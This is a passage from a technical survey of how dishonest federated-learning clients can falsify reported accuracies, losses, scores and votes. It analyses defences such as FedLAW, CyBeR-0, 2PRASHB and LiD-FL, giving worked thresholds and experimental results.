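Sampling doesn't always help the attacker, however. When the server averages reported accuracies to choose between the 0.90 model and the 0.70 model, the threshold is 16.7% liars. If 20% of evaluators lie and all of them report, the 0.70 model wins every time. With random panels of 11, it needs at least two liars on the panel and wins about 68% of the time. Sampling therefore prevents some failures when the full set of evaluators would always choose the wrong model, though it causes occasional failures when the full set would have chosen correctly.

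Combining reports from several rounds effectively enlarges the panel. *Federated Testing (FedTest)* (2025), a scheme in which clients test models for the server, relies partly on this. It argues that false scores have negligible influence because it uses historical data and doesn't depend on just two or three users. If 20% of clients lie, three panels of 11 pooled into one vote would have a dishonest majority about once in 18,000 votes, which supports the argument as far as unlucky draws are concerned. But pooling only works while the thing being scored stays the same, as a hyperparameter setting does, and a global model changes every round. And when scores are averaged, the 20% who lie shift the result by the same amount however long the history is.

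### The same choice in every round

Each round of training starts from the model that won the previous round, so losses can accumulate. A toy model gives an idea of how fast. Suppose that in every round the best candidate improves accuracy by g points and the worst one reduces it by d, that honest evaluators always choose the best, and that attackers win a share p of the rounds. The average change per round is

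$$(1-p)\,g - p\,d$$

and progress stops when p reaches g/(g + d). If the best candidate gains 1 point and the worst loses 0.5, the attackers have to win two thirds of the rounds to stop progress. If even the worst honest candidate improves the model slightly, they can slow training down but never stop it.

How hard it is for liars to win two thirds of the rounds depends on the selection rule. With a majority vote in panels of 11, about 56% of all clients would have to lie. With averaged accuracies and 100 evaluators who all report, two liars are enough. The two candidates differ by only 1.5 points, so the threshold share of liars is just under 1.5%, and two liars win every round. The model then loses half a point per round instead of gaining a whole point. A few liars can do only a little damage in each choice, but that limit applies to each round separately, so the losses can add up.

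### Adding a poisoned candidate

The attack becomes much more efficient if the malicious clients can also submit a candidate. Suppose that they offer a model which loses 20 points, with everything else in the toy model unchanged. Progress now stops when

$$p = \frac{1}{1+20} \approx 4.8\%$$

so winning about one round in 21 is enough, because each success undoes 20 good rounds. With a majority vote and panels of 11, attackers reach that rate when about 27% of clients lie, compared with 56% when they can only pick the worst honest candidate. At 20% they don't stop training, but the average gain falls from 1 point per round to about 0.76.

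If the server averages accuracies, the attackers can win every round by making their candidate just good enough to stay within the per-choice limit, without waiting for a panel that happens to favor them. With 10% liars, a poisoned model 10 points below the best candidate always wins. The best candidate would have raised the global model's accuracy by one point, so the poisoned one lowers it by nine, and the attackers can repeat this in the next round. This does far more harm than occasionally getting a terrible model chosen. A moderately bad model is probably also harder to tell from an honest one that happened to train badly.

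Gains and losses are fixed in the toy model, but they vary in real training. Accuracy usually rises quickly at first and slowly later, so a damaged model might recover 20 points in far fewer than 20 rounds. If recovery took five rounds, the attackers would have to win about 17% of rounds to cancel out the progress, instead of 5%. But if a poisoned model wins the last round, there is no time to recover.

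A server can speed up recovery by keeping earlier global models among the candidates, so that honest evaluators can vote the old model back in after a bad round. The first honest win after an attack only restores the old model, so a round adds a point only if honest evaluators win it and also won the one before. If attackers win a fraction p of rounds, the average gain per round becomes (1 − p)² points. This is still 0.90 when attackers win 5% of rounds, the rate that would otherwise halt progress. However, evaluators have more models to test, and attackers still win the rounds they would have won anyway, possibly including the last.

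How easily attackers can get a poisoned model into the vote depends on where the candidates come from. In Yi and colleagues' scheme, the server builds both candidates from all the clients' updates, with filters designed for two opposite kinds of poisoning. A malicious client can influence both models but can't submit its own. Liu and colleagues' *LiD-FL* is more exposed because its server picks one random client per round, adds that client's update to a stored model, and puts the result straight to the vote. If 60% of clients are malicious, a poisoned model enters the vote in about 60% of rounds.

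### What experiments have measured

Few experiments directly measure false choices between global models. Mazetto and Zarpelão come closest in *A Triad of Defenses to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), where they vary the share of clients that deliberately pick the worst global model. They divide the MNIST digits evenly among 50 clients, so each has 200 images for validation. The server forms 25 random groups of three clients, which can overlap, and averages the models within each group. It then sends all 25 resulting global models to every client.

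Each honest client tests the 25 models on its validation images, picks the one with the highest F1 score, and trains it further in the next round. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A malicious client instead picks the model with the lowest score. After training, the clients classify new images by a majority vote among the 25 models.

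Performance stayed stable until about half of the clients were malicious, then accuracy and F1 fell significantly. The system always performed better than ordinary federated averaging with a single global model. Mazetto and Zarpelão describe the result in words and a curve, without exact figures, and don't state which poisoning attack, if any, accompanied the false choices.

The clients in this experiment don't elect a shared winner, although the breaking point at one half resembles the threshold for a majority vote. A false choice affects the malicious client's own model first and reaches other clients only through the group averages. Mazetto and Zarpelão argue that the system should hold as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, because a majority vote decides the final predictions. But that vote is among 25 models, each of which combines the work of three clients. If one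 malicious member were enough to ruin a group's model, most of the models would be bad once about 21% of clients were malicious, since 0.79³ is just under one half. At 50%, only about three of the groups would have no malicious members. Performance held up far beyond 21%, which suggests that a single bad choice does its group only mild harm, perhaps because the other two members dilute its effect.

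The paper's other experiments suggest how much false choices matter. In those, malicious clients corrupted their training data or their models but apparently chose among the global models honestly. On MNIST, the F1 score stayed above 0.8 with 90% of clients malicious under three of the four attacks, and at about 0.9 with up to 70% malicious under the fourth, which adds random noise to the model. With false choices, the drop came earlier, at around 50%, so they probably did weaken the defence. Mazetto and Zarpelão also tested the system without the step in which clients choose the best model, and it did worse against every attack, so honest choices evidently helped filter out poisoned models.

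This is an easy case because MNIST is divided evenly among the clients, and honest clients with similar data will mostly agree on which models are bad. The same paper also uses phone sensor readings from 30 volunteers, which vary naturally from person to person, but it reports the false choices only on MNIST. A master's dissertation of the same title by Mazetto (2025) adds a third dataset, on air quality, and a fifth poisoning attack, but its one experiment with malicious votes again uses MNIST, with the same numbers of clients and groups.

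Other experiments combine false reports with poisoning, which is realistic but makes it hard to separate their effects. In *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (2020), a small committee of clients scores the updates that others submit, and each update receives the median score. Malicious clients add random noise to their updates and, when on the committee, give such updates scores between 90% and 100%. Only 10% of clients are active at a time, and a fifth of those form the next committee, so the committee contains 2% of all clients. This system withstood a much higher share of malicious clients than plain averaging or a coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter separately. However, the committee scored individual updates, not finished global models.

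Liu and colleagues come closer to a real election, since all clients vote on the same list of global models. They simulate 35 clients, of which 40%, 60% or 80% are Byzantine on FEMNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. By default, the Byzantine clients use the "Worst" voting attack. They compare this with the "Random" voting attack only in the 60% case on FEMNIST. In the 40% case, the server keeps one model and each vote is between two, so the 21 honest clients, when they agree, can outvote the 14 Byzantine ones. In every run, the Byzantine clients send both harmful updates and false votes. Without a run in which the same clients poison their updates but vote honestly, the results can't show how much of the damage came from the votes.

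## When reported losses decide who trains and how the model moves

A client can steer training by reporting a false number, even if clients never vote on a finished model. Some servers use reported losses to decide which clients train next, whether to undo the last round, or how much weight each client's update gets. In other systems, clients send only a few scores, and the server uses them to compute how to change the model. Whether a malicious client gains by overstating or understating its loss depends on the system.

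### Choosing the clients with the highest losses

Training can go faster if it concentrates on the clients that the current model performs worst for. In Power-of-Choice, which Yae Jee Cho and colleagues proposed in 2020, the server sends the global model to a random group of clients. Each client reports its loss, and the server picks those with the highest losses to train that round. According to Németh and colleagues, the method took half as many iterations as random selection to reach 60% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images.

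A client can get itself chosen for training by reporting a high loss, and can then send a poisoned update. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, tested loss-based selection with 345 clients, all honest. In each round, the server asked 32 clients for their losses and picked seven to train. With those numbers, a client that always reports the highest loss would train in 9.3% of rounds, compared with an average of 2%.

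A group of liars gains much more. If 35 of the 345 clients, about 10%, always reported higher losses than the honest ones, they would fill about 3.2 of the seven places per round on average, compared with 0.7 under random selection. They would hold a majority of the places in about 41% of rounds, compared with 0.25% under random selection. A defence that needs most updates in a round to be honest would therefore often fail. These figures are calculated from the selection rule, and no experiment has measured them.

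Capping the reported losses would do little, because only their order matters. A malicious client only needs to report a loss slightly higher than most of the others. If the server rejected unusually high losses, it would also exclude honest clients with unusual data, whom the method is meant to find.

Németh and colleagues warn that malicious clients may change their behaviour or data to make the server more likely to select them. A client could, for instance, mislabel its own examples and then truthfully report the high loss that results. In the paper's own example, the server prefers clients with small updates, so an attacker can get picked over honest clients by training a backdoor with a very low learning rate, which keeps its update small.

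### Undoing a round when the average loss rises

Assumpcao and Villas also use the reported losses to judge the previous round. Their system, FPP, is compatible with secure aggregation, which lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual ones. The server therefore can't inspect an update for signs of poisoning. Instead, it averages the losses that clients report when it selects them for training, and discards the latest model if

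$$e_t > \gamma\, e^*$$

where *eₜ* is the new average, *e*\* is the average for the last approved model, and γ is 1.25 in the experiments. A model that raises the average loss by more than 25% is thus replaced by the last approved one.

In the paper's text, the server compares the new average loss with the previous round's, while the pseudocode uses the last approved model's. Comparing only with the previous round would let a second poisoned model pass if its loss was about the same as the first's.

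After each round, the server multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in it by 0.85 if the round was discarded or by 1.2 if it was approved, with reputation capped at 1. The server is more likely to ask clients with higher reputations for their losses, which is the first step towards being selected for training.

The main experiments have 12 clients, nine of which report losses in each round. If *m* of the nine lie, and the model is really no better or worse than the last approved one, each liar has to report more than

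$$1 + \frac{(\gamma-1)\times 9}{m}$$

times the honest loss to trigger a rollback. To prevent one, the best they can do in a single round is to report a loss of zero. The table gives both limits, as multiples of the honest loss before the round.

| Liars among nine evaluators | Loss each must exceed to force a rollback | Highest true loss they can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
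| 3 | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.25 |

One lying client can cancel a good round by reporting a little over three times the honest loss, which may not look suspicious when the clients' data varies. Hiding a bad round is harder because losses can't go below zero. A single lying client raises the tolerated increase in loss only from 25% to 41%.

With 12 clients of equal reputation, one liar would be among the nine evaluators in 75% of rounds and could cancel every one of them. It could also avoid the reputation penalty, which falls on the clients that trained. After a rollback, the server draws a new group and collects new losses, which it uses only to choose who trains. If the liar is drawn again, it can report a loss of zero this time and stay out of training. Honest clients that trained in the cancelled rounds lose reputation instead. If more than about 53% of their rounds are cancelled,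 their reputations tend to fall overall, which would make the liar even more likely to be drawn as an evaluator.

A malicious evaluator could also prevent a rollback by first raising the stored average. If it inflates the average by just under 25% in each of four rounds, the server approves all four, and the stored value reaches 2.4 times the true loss. In the fifth round, the evaluator reports zero, and the server accepts a poisoned model with 3.4 times the original loss. The attacker must be selected as an evaluator in all five rounds, because one round of honest reports resets the average. The chance of this is about 24% if reputations are equal.

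Assumpcao and Villas didn't test false losses. Their attacker was one client of 12 that sent either random noise or a reversed update. Against both attacks, FPP and a trimmed mean of the updates reached about 80% accuracy, whereas Power-of-Choice and plain averaging failed. The attacker's reputation fell to around 0.05, while those of the honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. The rollback therefore worked when the reports were true. Since the server sees each loss separately, it could take their median instead of their average. If up to four of nine clients lied, the median would still fall within the range of the honest losses.

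### Weights that depend on reported losses

A server can let every client train and use their reported losses to decide how much each update counts. Németh and colleagues describe one such method, q-FFL, which gives more weight to clients with a large error to make the model's accuracy more even across clients. A malicious client can therefore gain influence under q-FFL by overstating its loss. Under FedLAW, the method proposed in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, it should understate its loss instead, because a high loss counts against a client.

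FedLAW needs two exchanges with the clients per round. The server first collects their updates, combines them using the current weights, and sends back the resulting provisional model. The clients then report their losses and gradients on it. (A gradient shows how the loss changes as each parameter changes.) Client *i* gets the score

$$h_i = w_i + \alpha\beta\; g_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j w_j\,\tilde g_j\Big) - \beta f_i$$

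where *wᵢ* is its current weight, *gᵢ* its first gradient, *g̃ⱼ* the gradients on the provisional model and *fᵢ* its reported loss. The step sizes α and β control how fast the model and the weights change. The middle term is large when a client's gradient points the same way as the group's. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores and gives the rest a weight of zero.

A client can raise its score by understating its loss, but only by up to β times its true loss, because the theory requires reported losses to be non-negative. A client that sends a reversed update still loses points on the middle term. The defence would be much weaker without that term. The paper tests a variant that relies on losses alone, which was slower to exclude attackers who reversed their updates because the losses they reported looked normal. If those attackers had reported zero loss, the variant would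 have ranked them among its best clients.

Under the threat model, attackers can send any gradient and any loss, but the guarantees hold only if attackers are a minority and no malicious gradient is longer than the longest honest one. The server can enforce the second condition by shortening long gradients. Under these conditions, the paper's main resilience theorem limits how far the combined gradient can be from the average of the honest gradients. This limit loosens as honest losses differ more. A separate theorem covers attackers who falsify both their losses and their gradients.

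FedLAW also caps each client's weight. If the server expects 80 attackers among 200 clients, it keeps 120 clients and gives each a weight of 1/120. The cap doesn't limit a group's combined weight, so if all 80 attackers were among the 120, they would hold two thirds of the total.

The main experiments used 200 clients, 10% to 40% of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, when 40% of clients mislabelled their training data, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for the best competing defence. With reversed updates and more varied data, it reached 59.4%, compared with 56.2%. FedLAW did worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, against the "Little Is Enough" attack, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones. With 40% attackers and the less varied data, its accuracy fell to 7.5%, slightly below the 9.0% from plain averaging.

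These attacks target the updates. In the earlier test with false losses, the malicious clients' average weight fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001 by about round 22 when they reported the honest clients' average loss. Understating the loss by one standard deviation, the largest understatement tested, delayed the drop no longer than understating it by 0.3 standard deviations.

The paper doesn't test larger lies, arguing that a server could easily filter out losses more than 1.5 or two standard deviations below the mean. That would work against a few liars but not against 40% of all clients, because the server has to calculate the mean and standard deviation from all the reports, including the false ones. If a fraction β of clients (here the malicious fraction, not the step size) all report the same loss, its distance from the overall mean can never exceed

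$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}$$

standard deviations. For 10% liars, this is three, but for 40% it is only 1.22, however low the reported loss. A filter based on medians has much the same trouble. If the honest losses follow a bell curve and 40% of clients report a loss five standard deviations below the honest average, that loss is only about 1.4 scaled median deviations from the overall median, well inside the usual cut-off of three. The middle term of the score might still expose these attackers, but nobody has shown that it would.

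A server with suitable data can avoid relying on reported losses. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), a trusted server itself calculates the loss of each client's update and uses only the updates with the lowest losses. Clients don't report losses, so they can't falsify them, and the method needs only one honest client per round.

### Training on scores alone

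A neural network can have millions of parameters, so sending updates takes a lot of bandwidth. Clients can use less by sending only scores for a set of trial changes to the model. These scores directly determine the next model, so a false score has a lot of influence.

*EvoFed* (Rahimi, Bhatti and colleagues, 2023) borrows this idea from evolutionary algorithms, which improve a solution by trying random variations. The server and all clients share a random seed, so they can generate the same *N* altered copies of the global model without sending them. Each client trains the model on its own data and then computes the fitness of each copy as minus the squared distance between that copy and the trained model. Fitness therefore doesn't measure accuracy or loss. The client sends only the *N* fitness values, which cuts communication by more than 98.8% on FashionMNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10.

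The server averages these values, weighting client *j* by its batch size *bⱼ*:

$$F = \frac{\sum_j b_j\, f_j}{\sum_j b_j}$$

Everyone then moves the model by an amount proportional to the sum of the *N* random changes, each multiplied by its average fitness. The copies come in pairs, one with a random change added and one with the same change subtracted. The difference between the pair's fitness values shows how far training moved the model in the direction of that change.

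The formula puts no limit on a fitness value. Suppose there are 100 clients with equal weights, and 99 honest ones report that the first copy of a pair is better than its mirror image by 0.02. One liar reports that it is worse by 10. The average difference is

$$\frac{99\times 0.02 - 10}{100} \approx -0.08$$

so the model moves the wrong way, and four times as far as it should have moved the right way. The liar knows all the random changes and can do this for every pair at once. Rejecting positive values, which are impossible for an honest client, wouldn't help, because the liar can make the first copy's fitness very negative. As with uncapped losses in model choice, one client is enough.

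A server can guard against false reports by replacing the average with a more robust rule. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Zero-Order Optimization* (2024) introduces CyBeR-0, which applies a trimmed mean directly to the scores. Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025) extend the method in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*. They note that the earlier proof covered only clients with similar data and convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. The new analysis covers neural networks and heterogeneous data.

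In CyBeR-0, each client measures its loss after a small step in a random direction *z* and after an equal step the opposite way. It reports

$$g = d\,\frac{F(w+\mu z)-F(w-\mu z)}{2\mu}$$

where *w* is the current model, *d* its number of parameters, *μ* the size of the step and *F* the client's loss. The report is therefore a comparison between two losses, much like the difference within an EvoFed pair. The server takes a trimmed mean of the reports for each direction. If it dropped just one report at each end in the EvoFed example, the liar's −10 would disappear and the result would be 0.02 again.

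Egger and colleagues tested CyBeR-0 on MNIST with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine, and 64 random directions. The attackers falsified the scores themselves, so the experiment directly tests false reports. For each rule, the table shows the best accuracy reached during training under the most damaging attack, averaged over five runs. Plain federated averaging reached 91.0% with no attackers.

| Rule for combining reports | Clients send scores | Clients send full updates |
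|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 69.9% | 41.7% |
| Krum | 34.7% | 23.9% |
| Trimmed mean after mixing | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| Krum after mixing | 56.9% | 50.0% |

Krum uses only the report of the client closest to its neighbours. Mixing first averages each client's report with the most similar ones, to reduce the effect of varied data. The paper says that mixing improves robustness against every attack not specifically designed to exploit it, but in its own results, mixing lowered the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 71.2% to 59.2% when attackers reversed the sign of their scores.

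The trimmed mean on scores was the best of these methods, but the worst attack still lowered its accuracy by about 21 points compared with training without attackers. The drops were smaller when the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an existing language model, with three attackers among 12 clients and a single random direction at a time. The worst attack reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 91.6% at judging sentiment, from 84.3% to 76.1% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 94.7% to 87.7% at sorting questions by topic. In a separate test with 16 clients, four attackers did about as much harm as two, but six did noticeably more.

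The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the settings in which the method was tested, though the method worked fairly well there. The theory shows that training approaches a region where the honest clients' average loss is nearly flat, provided that fewer than half of the clients are attackers and the method uses enough random directions. For 30 honest clients, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 890 directions, but the experiments used only 64 or one.

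### Watching how a client's loss changes

All the defences so far compare a client with the others. *FL-LTD*, the method in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, published in January 2026, compares each client with its own past. After every round, the server calculates the relative change in the client's reported training loss ℓ:

$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1}+\epsilon}$$

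The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if Δ exceeds an upper threshold, which may indicate an attack, or if Δ is below a lower threshold while the loss is still high, which may mean the client isn't training. A flagged client's update gets a reduced weight for a fixed number of rounds, and the count restarts if the client is flagged again. If the reduced weight were 0.1, one flagged client among five would have 2.4% of the total weight instead of 20%. The paper doesn't give the values it used for the weight or the thresholds.

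In a very small experiment, five clients with heterogeneous MNIST data trained for 20 rounds, and one of them began to falsify its reported loss after a warm-up phase. The final accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with plain federated averaging.

That difference is hard to interpret, because plain federated averaging doesn't use reported losses, so false losses alone couldn't have affected the global model. Something else must have reduced the accuracy to 0.41, perhaps a harmful update from the same client or the uneven data. The paper doesn't explain the low accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much harm false losses did or how much of that harm the detector prevented.

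The false losses in the experiment changed abruptly, which is what the detector is designed to detect. The paper reports no test with a client whose false losses follow a smooth, plausible trend, though such a trend is easy to invent. A client could report a loss that falls by 5% per round, from 2.3 in the first round to about 0.9 in the twentieth, while sending any update it liked. It would never be flagged if 5% lies between the two thresholds. An honest client with difficult data may be flagged, because its loss can level off at a high value and trigger the lower threshold.

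The formula also misses lies that are consistent from the start. If a client always reports twice its true loss, the relative changes stay practically the same, so its trend looks no more suspicious than it would with true reports, unless the doubled loss levels off high enough to be flagged. But under a rule like Power-of-Choice, the server would pick that client for training far more often.

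## Voting schemes designed for dishonest voters

Some voting schemes assume that a share of the voters will lie. Two of them, from overlapping groups of researchers, differ in how many malicious clients they allow. In 2PRASHB, Yi and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and let every client choose between two candidate models in each round. In LiD-FL, Liu and colleagues allow most clients to be malicious. The server then can't tell which single model is good, so it keeps a short list of models and tries to keep at least one good one on it.

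### Two filters and one vote

A server that merges clients' updates must rely on assumptions about which ones are malicious, and Yi and colleagues describe two attacks that call for opposite assumptions. In a siege attack, the malicious updates lie outside the range of the honest ones. In a sneak attack, they lie among the honest ones and pull the average slightly to one side.

Suppose five clients each send the server one number, −3, 0, 2, 2 and 3, and two of them are malicious. If the attackers sent −3 and 0, the honest clients' average is 2.33, and the server should drop the two outliers. If the attackers sent the two 2s, the honest average is 0, and the server should drop the identical pair. The server receives the same five numbers either way, so no rule based on the numbers alone can be right in both cases.

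2PRASHB prepares one candidate for each case. At the start of a round, the server sends out the global model, and each client returns its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. The server then applies two filters, which both depend on *f*, the largest number of malicious clients it is prepared for among its *n* clients. The inner filter finds a tight group of *n* − *f* updates and averages it. The outer filter finds a tight group of *f* updates, discards it and averages the rest. In the example, with *n* = 5 and *f* = 2, the inner filter gives 2.33 and the outer filter gives 0. (One version of the algorithm, 1-center, measures tightness by the largest distance from a group's central member. The other, 1-mean, uses the sum of squared distances.)

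The server applies each of the two averages to the global model and sends both resulting models to every client. Each honest client measures both models' losses on a fresh batch of its own data and votes for the one with the lower loss. The model with more votes becomes the next global model. Each client could instead adopt the model it prefers, but the system would end up with several global models.

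The server offers only two candidates so that the honest vote can't split. In Yi and colleagues' hardest tests, 14 of 35 clients were malicious. The 21 honest clients can outvote them when there are two candidates, but if there were three and the honest votes split 11 to 10 between two good models, the bad one would win with 14.

Even with two candidates, the better model needs 18 votes, so it loses if more than three of the 21 honest clients vote for the wrong one. If each honest client independently made that mistake 10% of the time, the attackers would win about 15% of elections. With seven malicious clients, the better model could lose ten honest votes and still win, and the attackers would win fewer than one election in 10,000. Honest clients are most likely to make mistakes when the two candidates are almost equally good, which limits the damage.

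Because both candidates are new, the clients can't choose to keep the previous model when both are bad. Adding the previous model as a third option would bring back the splitting problem. A second two-way vote, between the winner and the previous model, would avoid that problem, but 2PRASHB doesn't include one.

### What Yi and colleagues proved and measured

The proofs cover the inner filter used alone, without a vote. Take any group *S* of *n* − *f* updates, such as the honest ones, and let *x̄* be its average. If fewer than half of the clients are malicious, the output *R* of the 1-center filter satisfies

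$$\lVert R-\bar{x}\rVert \;\le\; \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert, \qquad \lambda=\frac{(2\sqrt2+1)\,f}{n-f}$$

The filter's error is at most λ times the distance between the two most different honest updates. No filter can achieve a λ below *f*/(*n* − *f*), and this one is within a factor of about 3.8 of that minimum. For 35 clients, λ is 0.36 when the server prepares for three attackers and a loose 2.55 when it prepares for 14. The guarantee is enough for training to approach a point where the loss is nearly flat if clients have similar data, but if their data differs, an error remains that doesn't shrink with more rounds.

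The outer filter has no such guarantee, since it can keep extreme updates and discard a tight group of honest ones. The safety of the two-phase algorithm therefore depends on honest clients voting down the outer candidate whenever it is bad. Yi and colleagues leave the theory of the complete algorithm to future work.

They tested it by training a neural network on a sample of FEMNIST for 1,500 rounds. The attackers sent harmful updates and voted for the candidate with the higher loss. The table gives the lowest accuracy across six types of harmful update, or seven for varied data, averaged over five runs. The first figure in each pair is for the 1-center version.

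| Malicious clients out of 35 | 2PRASHB, similar data | Best other rule, similar data | 2PRASHB, varied data | Best other rule, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.76, 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.12 |

Centred clipping, which shortens updates that are too long, was always the best of the other rules. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, with similar data and seven malicious clients, the lowest accuracies were 0.46 and 0.47 for 2PRASHB and 0.29 for centred clipping.

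In a separate comparison with seven malicious clients and similar data, adding the second candidate and the vote improved accuracy most against two of six attacks. In the "omniscient" attack, the attackers know the honest updates and push hard against their average. Against it, the inner filter alone reached an accuracy of 0.12 in its 1-center version, and adding the outer filter and the vote raised this to 0.80. Against an attack that shifts updates by 20 standard deviations, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.73. Under the other four attacks, the two designs differed by at most 0.04.

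Those two attacks, however, are easy for the outer filter to catch. All the malicious clients send the same vector, so their updates form the tightest possible group, and Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm easily filters out identical updates. A careful attacker would spread its updates out. The weakest results, 0.30 and 0.35 in the table, came from an attack in which each malicious client reverses its own update, so the malicious updates differ from one another. Accuracy under that attack varied widely between runs. With mislabelled training data and the same 14 attackers, plain averaging did better than 2PRASHB, at 0.57 compared with 0.44 and 0.43.

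Differences between clients' data probably hurt the vote as well as the filters. With 14 attackers, 18 of the 21 honest clients have to prefer the same candidate, and clients with different classes of images will agree less often. Honest updates also differ more, which makes malicious ones harder to filter out. The experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Keeping a list when most voters lie

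Once most clients are malicious, no vote can reliably identify a single good model. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest and all back model A. The attackers can put 14 of their 21 votes on a poisoned model B, which leaves two equal blocs and no way to tell which is honest. For LiD-FL (list-decodable federated learning), Liu and colleagues borrow a solution from the theory of error-correcting codes, where a decoder can return a short list that includes the right answer when there are too many errors.

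The server keeps a list of *q* models, and each round has five steps:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and sends the model to that client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A malicious client can return anything.
3. The server applies the update and adds the resulting model to the list, which now has *q* + 1 models.
4. The server sends the whole list to every client. Each honest client votes for the model with the lowest loss on its validation data.
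5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

The attackers therefore don't win by getting the most votes. To remove a good model, they have to push it into last place. Suppose that all the honest clients vote for it. If there are *m* clients and a fraction γ of them is honest, the good model has γ*m* votes, and the attackers have (1 − γ)*m*. They have to bring each of the other *q* models at least level with it, counting ties in their favour, and that takes *q*γ*m* votes. They can't manage this if

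$$q\gamma m > (1-\gamma)m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{1}{\gamma}-1$$

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is 1/γ rounded down, which is why Liu and colleagues require *q* ≥ ⌊1/γ⌋.

For γ = 0.4, 1/γ is 2.5 and the list needs two models. With 35 clients, the good model gets 14 honest votes. To push it off the list, the attackers would have to give two rivals 14 votes each, which takes 28 votes, and they have only 21. If the list held only one model, they would need to lift just one rival, and 21 votes would easily be enough. The list needs five models when 80% of clients are malicious, and one when 60% or more are honest.

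Split honest votes are less of a problem in LiD-FL than in an election with one winner, where just over 1/*K* of the votes can be enough to win among *K* candidates. LiD-FL drops only one model per round, so if the honest votes go to two models, at least one of them survives. The surviving model may be the slightly worse one, though, and such small losses can recur every round.

The best model is certain to survive if it gets more than *m*/(*q* + 1) votes. With 35 clients and a list of two, this guarantee requires 12 of the 14 honest votes. If three honest clients vote for other models, the attackers can give two rival models 12 votes each, leaving the best model with 11, but only by splitting their own 21 votes almost evenly. By default, Liu and colleagues simulated attackers who all voted for the worst model, though they also tried random voting, which comes close to an even split.

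### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that the best model on the list improves over time if clients have similar data and each example's loss is strongly convex and smooth. Strong convexity means that the loss curves upward by at least a fixed amount α everywhere, and smoothness means that its gradient changes at a rate of at most *L*. Neural network losses generally aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover the networks in the experiments.

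Honest evaluations must also be accurate. With probability at least *p*, a client's estimate of a model's loss has to be within η of the true loss. Let *F* be the loss on the honest clients' data, *w*\* the parameters that minimise it, and *w*_T the best model on the list after *T* rounds. If there are enough clients, then with probability at least 1 − δ*T*,

$$\mathbb{E}[F(w_T)-F(w^*)] \;\le\; e^{-\frac{\alpha\gamma(1-\delta)}{Lq}\,T}\;\mathbb{E}[F(w_0)-F(w^*)]+\varepsilon$$

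$$\varepsilon=\frac{q\,(4\eta L+\sigma^2)}{2\alpha\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

Here δ is the chance that the vote in a given round drops a clearly best model, and σ² is an upper bound on the random noise in the gradients. The gap between the best model and the optimum shrinks exponentially until it reaches about ε.

The factor γ/*q* in the exponent has a simple explanation. The proof counts progress only in rounds where the server happens to pick the best model, which has a chance of at least 1/*q*, and also an honest client, which has a chance of γ. With γ = 0.4 and two models, that is one round in five. If *L* is ten times α and δ is negligible, cutting the initial gap by a factor of 100 takes about 230 rounds, compared with 46 if there were one model and every client were honest. (Both figures ignore ε.)

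The formula for ε above corrects a small slip in the published proof, in which 1 − δ multiplies the expression instead of dividing it. The difference is negligible when δ is small. A second slip matters more. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a count of independent votes falls far below its average, but it drops a square along the way. This makes the stated minimum number of clients too low. With the square restored, the condition is

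$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\ln(1/\delta)}{2\left(\gamma p^{\,q+1}-\frac{1}{q+1}\right)^2}$$

For γ = 0.4, *q* = 2 and *p* = 0.98, the published formula requires about 120 clients for the result to hold with 95% probability after 1,500 rounds. The corrected formula requires about 1,100, while the experiments used only 35.

### How long the list should be

The condition on *m* makes sense only if the expression in brackets is positive, so that

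$$\gamma\,p^{\,q+1} > \frac{1}{q+1}$$

The left side is a cautious estimate of the share of all clients that will vote honestly and correctly for the best model. It contains *p* to the power *q* + 1 because a client must estimate the loss of all *q* + 1 models accurately to be sure of voting correctly. The right side is the share of votes that keeps a model out of last place. The table shows the results for γ = 0.4 and 35 clients, 14 of them honest.

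| List size *q* | Accuracy *p* must exceed | Honest votes that guarantee survival | Rounds needed, relative to *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.941 | 12 of 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.889 | 9 of 14 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.871 | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 6 of 14 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.867 | 4 of 14 | 4 |

The shortest permitted list leaves little room for honest mistakes. Lengthening the list from two models to four lowers the required accuracy from about 0.94 to 0.87 but doubles both the number of rounds and ε. Beyond six models, the required accuracy rises again because each client has more models to evaluate correctly.

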